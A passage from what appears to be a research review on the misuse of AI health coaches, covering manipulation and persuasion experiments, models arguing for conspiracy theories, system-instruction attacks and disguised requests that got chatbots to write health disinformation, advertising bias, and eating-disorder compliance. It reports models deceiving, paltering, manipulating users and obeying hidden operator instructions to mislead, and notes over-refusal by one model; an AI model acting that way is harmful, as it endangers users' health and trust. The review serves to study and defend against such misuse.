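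These counts are approximate. The judging model was about 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts, but it agreed with non-experts only 57% of the time on examples chosen to be difficult. Experts agreed with the model somewhat more than with the non-experts, but still only weakly. People often disagree about whether a message is a legitimate warning or an exaggerated appeal to fear.

More manipulation did not make the model much more persuasive about policy. The version told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies as the version given only a goal, but 56% of its participants strengthened their views, compared with 55% for the other version. Results were also similar for petitions (40% and 39%) and donations (15% for both). None of these differences in outcomes was statistically significant.

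The researchers also found that some tactics were associated with more belief change and others with less, but these correlations are hard to interpret. For example, a model might use fear more often with people who disagree with it, which would make fear look ineffective even if it worked.

Similarly, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not detectably better at changing beliefs or behaviour. Google ran the test with 610 British participants as part of its risk assessment before release, and measured behaviour by petitions and donations.

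Telling the model to manipulate clearly made a difference in the health experiment, although the policy results alone would suggest that such an instruction has little effect. The model told to manipulate persuaded 55.1% of people to switch supplements, compared with 40.7% for the model given only a goal. This difference of about 14 percentage points is larger than the gap between either version and the reviews, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

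Something other than the manipulative tactics may explain the difference. Participants also thought the model told to manipulate them was more knowledgeable and helpful than the other version, and somewhat less repetitive. The extra instructions may have given it more to say, or made it more likely to depart from the product description. Nobody counted the tactics in the health conversations, so the study can't show whether frightening people or being less boring made the difference.

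This uncertainty affects how a reviewer would look for misuse. If fear and guilt caused the effect, a reviewer could search for them in a coach's conversations. But if a livelier style was enough, an operator could get much of the same effect without using any of the eight tactics.

### How close the experiment came to harm

The model promoted the stronger, riskier supplement to some participants and the gentler one to others. The published totals combine both groups, so some of the people counted as switching under a manipulative model's influence ended up with the safer product. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the model may have done these people process harm by manipulating them, but their choice did not make them worse off.

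Neither supplement was an obviously bad choice. Someone who needs to fall asleep quickly might reasonably accept a groggy morning, while someone who drives to work might not. Persuading a person to switch between two defensible options is probably easier than persuading them to take something useless or dangerous. In real life, a doctor, a relative or a quick search might contradict the model's advice, but participants had only the material in the experiment and their own knowledge.

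Other features of the experiment probably made the model less persuasive than a commercial coach could be. Participants talked to it in a single session and had no history with it. The researchers did not study highly personalised persuasion or target vulnerable people, and they suggest both for future work.

Nobody took a supplement, so the experiment could not measure injury. Ethical rules would prevent researchers from promoting a harmful product to unsuspecting people, so experiments on covert steering will usually have to use harmless substitutes. King also warns that people may behave differently outside the laboratory.

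The experiment is most relevant to a coach that recommends one unfamiliar product over another, and much less relevant to one that tries to persuade someone to stop a familiar medicine, refuse a vaccine or keep to an extreme diet for weeks.

### Differences between countries

In the health experiment, participants in India were less likely than those in Britain and the United States to strengthen their preference, but more likely to ask for an adviser and to give up money for a trial. British and American participants did not differ detectably in their preferences or in asking for an adviser, but did differ in how often they gave up money.

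These comparisons combined all three groups, including the people who read the reviews, so they show that participants in India were more willing to try a supplement, but not that the AI influenced them more. The bonus may have been worth more to people in some countries than in others, and trust in the supposed health platform may also have varied.

These differences still matter for a company that sells worldwide, because the number of extra buyers depends on the starting rate as well as the odds ratio. At an odds ratio of 1.16, a country where 5% would have bought the product gains about 0.8 buyers per hundred people, while one where 20% would have bought it gains about 2.5. A test in Britain alone could therefore underestimate how many people a harmful product would reach in India, even if the model were equally persuasive in both countries.

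## Do false health claims persuade as well as true ones?

In most trials of AI health messages, the model argued for vaccination, cancer screening or exercise, all of which have good evidence behind them. Someone who misuses an AI health coach will often need it to argue for something false. If true claims are much more persuasive than false ones, the trials overstate what that person could achieve.

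The best evidence suggests that AI models can persuade undecided people of false claims about as well as true ones. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o was about as good at persuading people to believe a conspiracy theory as at persuading them to doubt it. However, most of the theories were unrelated to health, and the experiments did not measure health decisions.

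Either result would have been plausible beforehand. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, which tends to make them more convincing. Costello and colleagues cite *Just the Facts* (2026) for the view that AI conversations change minds mainly by supplying facts. But a model that is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and most people can't check it during a conversation.

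### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person to talk with a model that argued either for or against the theory. A typical conversation lasted five to ten minutes.

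The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, had removed most of the safeguards. The second used the standard GPT-4o. In both, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
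|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the difference in persuasiveness between true and false claims could easily be due to chance. Based on the published statistics, true claims were at most about 1 point more persuasive in the first experiment and 4 points in the second.

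Those limits assume that people's ratings would have stayed the same without a conversation. The experiments couldn't test this, because they had no control group that discussed something else. If ratings would have risen by 2 points anyway, the model without safeguards really raised belief by 11.7 points and lowered it by 14.1, a modest advantage for truth. The gap of about 26 points between the two groups doesn't depend on this assumption, so the model was clearly persuasive in at least one direction. Truth would have a large advantage only if ratings would have changed a lot without a conversation.

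The paper reports the 13.7-point rise as a standardised effect of 1.18, far above the usual threshold for a large effect. But the standardised figure depends on how much people's scores varied to begin with, and they varied little because the researchers had excluded anyone with a firm opinion. In the HPV vaccine trial, the spread of scores was about 25 points, which would make the same rise an effect of about 0.5.

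The averages also obscure a difference in how many people changed their minds substantially. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. The model persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, but it was better at getting people to abandon one. This difference could matter for health if people act only once they are nearly certain.

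OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o's willingness to promote conspiracy theories. The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their usual safeguards: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. GPT-5.2 refused to argue for the theories notably more often than the others. The main analysis included every conversation, whether or not the model cooperated, so the average for the four models reflects their willingness as well as their persuasive skill.

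### Trust and correction

In the first experiment, people's trust in AI rose more after the model argued for a conspiracy theory (0.51 points on a seven-point scale) than after it argued against one (0.37 points). They also rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and said it gave them more new information. The standard GPT-4o produced the same pattern.

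Costello and colleagues suggest that one reason is that participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so a model that argued against a theory challenged their judgement, while one that argued for it agreed with them. A health coach that tells users what they already half believe might benefit in the same way. If so, ratings of trust or satisfaction would be a poor way for a company to detect that its coach was misleading people.

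After the conversation, the researchers told people that the model might have lied to them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief in the theory by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. The same happened with the standard model.

The correction came under nearly ideal conditions, within minutes and from a model that had the full transcript, including the persuader's instructions. A doctor who sees a patient weeks later would know much less about what the coach had said, and the patient might already have stopped a medicine. Because the researchers corrected all the participants before letting them go, the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

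### Telling the model to be accurate

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and stayed about as good at refuting them. This is the study's strongest evidence that truth can have an advantage, but only when someone requires the model to be accurate.

Part of the change came from conversations in which the model failed to do as it was told. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really do so. Often it began by arguing for the theory, then presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The average for the remaining 85% must therefore have been higher than the overall rise of 4.8:

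(4.8 + 0.146 × 14.4) ÷ 0.854 ≈ 8.1 points

That is about two thirds of the 11.9-point rise in the second experiment. The January version of the paper reports a 67% reduction for these conversations, but its other figures fit much better if 67% of the effect remained. When the model did argue for a theory, it was still fairly persuasive without permission to lie.

The comparison between experiments is also less reliable than the comparisons within them, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the accurate or the unrestricted version. Participants in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second. But the model refuted theories about equally well in both, which suggests that the younger group wasn't simply harder to persuade.

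Costello and colleagues present the instruction as a proof of concept, not as protection against determined misuse. The operator of a coaching app could leave the instruction out.

### From conspiracy theories to health

In the first experiment, 101 people chose a theory about COVID-19. The model raised belief by 20.5 points when it argued for these theories and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued against them. Both changes were larger than average, so a health topic did not obviously make people more resistant to persuasion.

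But a belief about COVID-19 isn't necessarily a belief about what to do. Someone could accept the common theory that the virus came from a laboratory and still get vaccinated. It also isn't settled whether that theory is true, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that not all conspiracy theories are false. They chose conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with little evidence behind them.

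The results probably apply best to unfamiliar products, because someone who has never heard of a supplement is undecided about it, as the participants were. Someone who has taken a medicine for years is more like the people the researchers excluded for having firm opinions.

No published experiment appears to have measured people's intentions after a model argued against vaccination or medical treatment. *Does empathetic artificial intelligence influence users' intention to accept health misinformation?* (2026) comes close, but it examines willingness to accept false information rather than intention to refuse a treatment. Other research measures only belief. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), for example, a friendly chatbot made an incorrect statement about health or nutrition, and participants rated how strongly they believed it.

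There is even less evidence on what people do after seeing false health claims. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, found very little evidence linking false health information from AI to lasting changes in behaviour or to injury. *Generative AI and health misinformation* argues that a model's errors can influence decisions, citing tourism research in which incorrect travel information from ChatGPT changed where people intended to go.

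The effect of misinformation written by people is a rough guide to the effect of misinformation written by AI. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that such misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. But most of that evidence comes from brief exposure to posts or articles, and a model that answers objections for ten minutes might be more persuasive.

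### Recognising false health claims

True claims had a much larger advantage in an older experiment. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people a selection of tweets and asked whether each was true or false. Some tweets were real, and GPT-3 wrote the others. Most topics concerned health, such as vaccine safety, antibiotics and homeopathy for cancer.

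| Tweets | Judged true when accurate | Judged true when false |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Twitter users | 72% | 8% |
| Written by GPT-3 | 84% | 11% |

In an experiment, false tweets by GPT-3 fooled people slightly more often than false tweets by humans, by 3 percentage points. For accurate tweets, GPT-3's advantage in being believed was 12 points. Baydili and colleagues describe GPT-3's disinformation as more persuasive than human disinformation, but this goes further than the experiment, which measured whether people thought a tweet was accurate and did not test whether reading it changed their attitudes or intentions.

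The tweet experiment looks very different from the conspiracy study, where false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants in the tweet experiment knew that some tweets were false and were trying to spot them. Many of the myths were famous, including the flat Earth, and most participants had a degree. In the conspiracy study, participants had chosen a subject they were unsure about, and the model could respond to their doubts.

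Together, the two studies suggest that true health claims are more persuasive than false ones mainly when people already know enough to recognise the truth. For example, many people know that vaccines don't cause autism after years of public rebuttals.

### A friendly chatbot with false advice

A chatbot's conversational style can also make a false claim easier to believe. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 American adults that they were testing an AI health assistant, which then gave them incorrect information. Participants randomly assigned to a more conversational version of the assistant trusted it more.

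Some of the claims were extreme. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University's account of the study, cites a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found even claims like this more credible when the assistant was more conversational. This result compares only the two styles, so it doesn't show that most people believed the claims.

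Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to what they call the negative machine heuristic, people's habit of assuming that machines can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style weakened that assumption. It did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the study. The conversational version used greetings and small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat, and displayed its replies letter by letter as if typing. Coaching apps commonly have features like these, and developers can add them without intending harm.

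Every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether style makes false claims more persuasive to a greater degree than it does true ones. It probably makes both more persuasive. The assistant also followed a script, and participants could only choose a question from a list, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a conversation about a person's own illness.

The researchers also tested ways to prompt people to check the information. Some participants had to click a button to verify it, some could choose to, some saw only a warning icon, and the rest had no way of checking. The icon did not reduce trust. People who used the button found the information less credible, but only 61 of the 122 who had a choice clicked it. Those 61 may have been more suspicious from the start, which could explain part of the effect among them. The results from the group that had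 to click are better evidence that checking itself helps.

People may check even less in everyday life. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 adults, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 (19%) had checked the information elsewhere and 30 (48%) had followed it. People were less likely to check or follow information from chatbots than from search engines and health websites. These percentages are rough because they are based on only 63 users, and people's habits may have changed since as chatbots became more common.

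### Harm without a false claim

A persuader often doesn't need to lie. In all three GPT-4o experiments, an AI fact-checker rated most of the model's claims in favour of conspiracy theories as accurate. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, belief in the theory still rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third.

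These conversations may differ in other ways, since some theories have more real evidence than others. But the results show that a model can make a weak claim more believable without saying much that is false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to mislead. A model might emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side so that they seem to imply a third.

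The coach in the weight-loss app could do the same by describing one trial in which people lost weight and leaving out three in which they didn't. A verification button like the one in Liao and Sundar's experiment might even reassure users, because it would confirm each of the coach's claims.

*The Resilience of Attitude Toward Vaccination* (Béchard, Gramaccia and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "reinformation" for heavily slanted material, including health news, that can contribute to vaccine hesitancy even when it isn't outright disinformation.

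Some commercial claims are also too broad for a fact-checker to settle. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had hidden incentives, including one to convince people that paid mental health tools are generally more effective than free practices. A model could support that claim with real studies of paid apps, and a user would have to know about the studies of free alternatives to notice that they had been left out.

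The evidence on health coaches already includes messages that are true but selective. Everyone in the supplement experiment by Akbulut and colleagues saw only partial information, so we can't tell how many people would have chosen the promoted supplement after hearing both sides.

Praise and appeals to willpower may contain no factual claim at all. A coach can congratulate a user on eating less each week, treat hunger as a test of character, or remind them that they promised not to give up. A fact-checker could not rate these messages true or false, but they could help keep someone on a dangerous diet.

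The evidence that this would work is indirect and comes mainly from the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which planning and small commitments produced more signatures than facts did. Those experiments did not test whether encouragement can keep someone on a diet.

Rules about truthfulness therefore wouldn't prevent several of the most plausible kinds of harmful coaching. An instruction to be accurate would stop the coach from inventing a clinical trial, but not from omitting a side effect. Adding an instruction to disclose important risks could prevent that omission if the model knew the risks and the operator couldn't remove the instruction.

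Neither instruction would stop harmful praise. The same praise, like advice to track calories, could help one user and endanger another, so a reviewer would need to know about the user's health to tell which.

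## Who would aim a health coach at harm, and do models go along?

An operator, an advertiser, an outside campaigner or the user could turn an AI health coach towards harm. In tests, models have complied with all four to some degree. Some recent chatbots refused every request for health disinformation, while others wrote it most of the time. There is less evidence from real products, and many of the documented cases look like mistakes.

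| Who | What they gain | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sales of a product or subscription | The choice of model, its standing instructions and the user data it sees |
| Advertiser | Sales of its own brand | An advertisement that the model may read |
| Outside campaigner | Customers, or support for a cause | Web pages that the model may find, and posts written with a chatbot's help |
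| User | Help towards a goal that illness or fear may be driving | Their own messages |

### An operator's hidden instructions

The operator has the most control, and users can't see its standing instructions. In Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025), the researcher Ashley Hopkins predicts that people will inevitably exploit such weaknesses, "whether for financial gain or to cause harm".

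*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), by Modi, Menz and colleagues, with Hopkins as senior author, is the main test of this kind of access. The researchers gave five models standing instructions to answer health questions incorrectly in an authoritative, scientific tone, then asked each model ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 contained disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of its 20 answers. All five models date from 2024.

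A real seller would probably write subtler instructions. The operator of the weight-loss app wants sound answers to almost every question and a slanted answer about one supplement. A model may be less likely to refuse such instructions because they look like ordinary marketing. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, promoted supplements without disclosing its goal, although the products were fictitious.

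Newer models are not always harder to misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 went along with standing instructions to assert something it knew to be false more often than other recent Claude models did, if it judged the claim to be low-harm. A model could easily misjudge the harm of a claim about a supplement if it didn't know the product's risks.

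Anthropic also found that the safety instructions it gives the model on its own website, claude.ai, improved how the model handled harmful requests. Operators who build their own apps write their own instructions and could leave them out. A test of a company's own chatbot may therefore overstate how safe the same model would be in someone else's product.

There is some evidence of harmful instructions in public products. Modi and colleagues built a disinformation chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT. They also found other people's tools there already giving out health disinformation, according to Modi's employer, the University of South Australia (2025). The Daily Star's *Can AI chatbots easily be misused to spread credible health misinformation?* reports that there were two, and *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation* reports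 that 97% of the answers from such tools were disinformation.

Two chatbots are too few to show how common the problem is, and their creators may have believed the chatbots' claims. Baydili and colleagues argue that a false health claim is disinformation only if someone meant to deceive, and a commercial motive alone doesn't prove that intent.

### Refusing a task and behaving well during it

Whether a model refuses harmful tasks is a poor guide to how it behaves once it accepts one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, gave eight models 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as running a financial scam or spreading misinformation. GPT-4o played the target in each conversation, so no people were involved.

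Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks, while Mistral-7B, a small open model, accepted most of them. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted a task, it relied heavily on manipulative tactics. The comparison is imperfect because Liu and colleagues scored each model only on the tasks it accepted, and those tasks differed between models. Still, a high refusal rate offers little protection if the operator's aim looks innocent enough for the model to accept the task.

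The models also became more manipulative when they had information about the target's weaknesses. Even in tasks with an ethically neutral goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's use of guilt rose from 0.70 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 2. A health coach would get this kind of information in normal use, since people tell it about their moods, setbacks and worries about their bodies.

Pressure had a smaller effect. GPT-4o's average score for manipulative tactics in neutral tasks rose from 0.24 to 0.29 when the scenario included pressure such as a deadline or a penalty for failure. It rose only to 0.25 when the persuader stood to benefit from success. An operator's profit motive may therefore have little effect on the model unless the operator also tells it what to do.

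Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all the conversations, including its own. People who checked its judgements about tactics found them 92.6% accurate. It also rated itself the most persuasive of the four models compared, giving itself 3.78 out of 5 and GPT-4o 3.67. Its rating of itself is weak evidence that it would persuade real people.

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) cites other tests with similar results, in which both open and closed models frequently attempted persuasion on harmful topics when asked. Some later models are more reluctant. GPT-5.2, for example, often refused to promote conspiracy theories. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the refusal rates they reported are out of date.

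### Advertisers

An advertiser can influence a model's recommendations without giving it any instructions. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a November 2026 study by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. They gave 33 clinical cases written by physicians to 12 models, including some from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each case appeared either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement.

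Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it, an odds ratio of about 1.7. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

Patients would have trouble noticing this influence. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of the written answers the researchers checked. The shift was also often between clinically appropriate treatments, so a doctor who reviewed the answer might find nothing wrong with it.

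For the same reason, the study is better evidence of commercial bias than of danger to patients. Advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The maker of an established drug might therefore gain more from this kind of advertising than the seller of a useless remedy. The researchers did not measure whether the recommendations changed what patients took.

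The advertisement influenced the models because it was part of their input. An app could avoid this by showing advertisements to users without passing them to the model. The researchers recommend keeping promotional material separate from clinical advice and testing each system with and without the promotional material.

In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's tests of advertisements in ChatGPT and warn that commercial pressure could change companies' incentives to maintain safeguards.

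### Outside campaigners

Someone with no access to a health coach can still influence the text it draws on. In a test described in SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), Jeremy Snyder and colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots whether stem cells could help with Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. Clinics in several countries sell unproven stem-cell treatments for these conditions.

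The chatbots supplied 5,025 links in response to 540 queries. Businesses selling treatments received 23.4% of the links, while government and other public institutions received only 3.7%. These businesses accounted for 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. The differences suggest that developers can do a lot to keep sellers out of their chatbots' sources.

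Some of the businesses seem to have manipulated search results. About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy the researchers hadn't asked about. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. The clinics may have been targeting people who use search engines, but the chatbots linked to their pages too.

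The study shows that sellers can reach people through a chatbot without help from the company that runs it. However, a link is not a recommendation, and the study did not test whether anyone contacted a clinic.

A campaigner can also invent the evidence. In 2024, researchers made up an eye condition called "bixonimania" and put fabricated studies of it online to test how easily falsehoods enter AI systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper says the findings are similar to those of two studies in which chatbots did poorly on medical questions.

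Campaigners can also use chatbots to write false material. In September 2023, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues asked five chatbots for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer (*Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, 2024). ChatGPT, Google's Bard and a chatbot running Meta's Llama 2 wrote 113 of the 120 posts requested. Claude 2 and Microsoft's Copilot refused every request, including 160 in which the researchers disguised what they wanted.

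When Menz and colleagues requested disinformation, ChatGPT wrote all 40 posts and Copilot wrote none, although both used GPT-4. The safeguards around a model can therefore matter as much as the model itself. They can also weaken, since Copilot did produce disinformation when the researchers retested it 12 weeks later. Across both rounds, the three more compliant chatbots refused only 7 of 150 requests.

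In November 2025, Modi and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and six topics. The table shows how often each chatbot wrote disinformation.

| Chatbot and model | Direct requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 35 of 60 (58%) |
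| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 52 of 60 (87%) |

ChatGPT had improved greatly since 2023. Gemini, Bard's successor, had improved only for direct requests, so it would have looked as safe as Claude in a test limited to those. Even with no failures in 90 attempts, a model's true failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, published in November 2026, found even weaker safeguards in older models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under repeated pressure, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly all the medical disinformation that researchers requested. A version of GPT-4o in Copilot produced it in 35 of 50 cases.

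Campaigners can choose the most compliant chatbot, so the strictest ones do little to stop them. But these tests measured only whether a chatbot would write false material, not whether that material would reach people and persuade them.

### Users who ask for help with a harmful goal

Some users want a coach to push them towards a dangerous diet. The model doesn't have to change their minds, so whether it complies may matter more than how persuasive it is.

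In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested how three small open models responded to 11,712 requests about food. Some requests were ordinary and others asked for help with restrictive eating. Some also included a warning sign, such as a mention of an eating disorder. The table shows how often each model gave advice, with or without a caution.

| Model | Ordinary request, no warning sign | Restrictive request, no warning sign | Ordinary request, warning sign | Restrictive request, warning sign |
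|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 54% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 | 95% | 98% | 6% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 84% | 54% | 3% |

The models reacted much more to the warning sign than to the restrictive request. But people with eating disorders often hide their symptoms or don't recognise them, so a safeguard that depends on disclosure will miss many of these people. A coaching app might detect the danger better by using its records of a person's weight and eating.

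An eating-disorder specialist on the research team reviewed 268 of the answers. The specialist judged 71% of each model's answers unsafe when a restrictive request came without a warning sign. For ordinary requests without a warning sign, the unsafe share of answers that gave advice was 4% for Qwen and just over 30% for the other two models.

The specialist rated every complete refusal as safe, but a refusal isn't always helpful. Gemma refused 94% of ordinary food questions that came with a warning sign, which could leave someone trying to recover without an answer. The clinicians whom Pucci and colleagues consulted wanted responses to balance safety with empathy.

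All three models date from 2024 and are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They are still relevant because an operator can choose an older, cheaper model. The most recent comparison of larger models is a benchmark released in May 2026 by Mpathic, which AI developers pay to improve how their models handle risky conversations. Clinicians wrote and scored the benchmark's test conversations.

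Mpathic tested six leading models on eating disorders, and GeekWire reports that this was the weakest area for all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of harmful behaviour. GPT-5.2 was often supportive but was also the most likely to give harmful or risky information. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled obvious danger better than subtle signs. In one conversation, a model praised a user for behaviour that a clinician would have recognised as disordered eating.

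Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) quotes Mpathic's co-founder Danielle Schlosser as saying that "the model usually wants to agree with the user". She also said that advice tends to get worse during long conversations. Both problems would matter for a coach that someone uses every day. Mpathic has a commercial interest in finding such problems, though its results may still be right.

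In its 2025 report *Fake Friend*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged more than half of ChatGPT's responses to 1,200 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse to be harmful. In 2023, the group found harmful eating-disorder content in 41% of outputs from six AI tools, according to Gulf News' *AI is acting 'pro-anorexia' and tech companies aren't stopping it*. The two studies covered different topics and tools, so these figures don't show that chatbots became worse.

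### Tessa and other real cases

The best-known failure of a health chatbot probably did not involve misuse. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to support people with eating disorders. Tessa had been in use for more than a year and had received positive feedback before it began giving weight-loss advice, according to *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025). The charity shut it down in 2023 after an outcry on social media.

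According to the charity, Tessa was originally designed to give only a limited set of prewritten responses. The charity had nothing to gain from the weight-loss advice, which contradicted the chatbot's purpose. Testing the chatbot after each change might have helped, whereas better safeguards against malicious operators would not have.

Ordinary errors can be just as dangerous as deliberate harm. Two studies tested chatbots that nobody had told to cause harm. Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* describes the first, a 2026 study in which chatbots gave teenagers diet plans that were too low in calories and carbohydrates, even when the request was open-ended. The second, *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, found that advice on eating ranged from supporting a balanced diet to encouraging restriction.

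Error rates depend heavily on the questions. HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* (2026) reports that researchers judged nearly half of chatbots' health answers flawed and 19.6% highly problematic. But the researchers had written the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, according to BMJ Future Health (2026), so errors may be less common in everyday use. They also ran the tests in February 2025, and the models have changed since.

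Other cases look more like misuse. Pucci and colleagues cite 2024 news reports that Character.AI, which lets people create their own chatbots, hosted pro-anorexia bots aimed at young users. Some of the bots presented themselves as helping people become thinner, so someone had apparently chosen that aim. Axios reports that Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that some of its bots falsely claimed to be licensed medical professionals. That could be misuse if someone designed the bots to make the claim, or an error if the model invented it.

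None of these cases shows how persuasive the chatbots were. The charity withdrew Tessa because of what it wrote, and its advice could have been harmful whether or not anyone followed it. If a user started dieting after such a conversation, a case report couldn't show whether they would have done so anyway. People who seek out a pro-anorexia bot may already be restricting their food. Case reports also can't show how often users follow such advice, because they don't include users who ignored it or never mentioned it to anyone.

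Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a study in which 26 patients spent ten days using a chatbot built for people with eating disorders. Many of its answers were inappropriate or wrong, but none of the patients questioned them. This suggests that they trusted the chatbot, although they may not have acted on its answers.

Reporters are still finding new problems. In December, Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026) warned in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* that chatbots' advice could make eating disorders worse. But news coverage is likely to miss covert steering by an operator. A supplement recommendation in a weight-loss app would look normal, unlike weight-loss advice from an eating-disorder charity, which was obviously wrong. Users who couldn't see the coach's instructions would have little reason to complain, so the lack of well-documented cases is weak evidence that such steering is rare.

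## How much harm could a misused coaching app cause?

Nobody knows how many people a misused coaching app has injured, so any figure has to come from multiplying estimates. For the weight-loss app with a million users, extrapolating from the supplement experiment gives roughly 8,000 extra buyers. Under the assumptions below, about three of them would suffer a serious injury. The true number could be zero or several hundred, because the experiment was inconclusive and the danger of an invented supplement is unknown.

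The calculation is

extra injuries = users × share exposed × extra share who buy × share who keep taking it × chance of injury

The "extra share" leaves out people who would have bought the supplement anyway. To find the model's uplift, we also have to subtract the share who would have bought it because of advertisements or fake reviews.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) used this kind of calculation to study vaccine stories on Facebook. They defined a story's impact as the combination of exposure and persuasive influence, according to *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre.

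MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how researchers showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each changed their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine damages health. The researchers used this to predict the effects of 13,206 widely viewed links from the first three months of 2021, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

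| | Flagged as misinformation | Sceptical about vaccines but not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Estimated fall in intention per US Facebook user | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |

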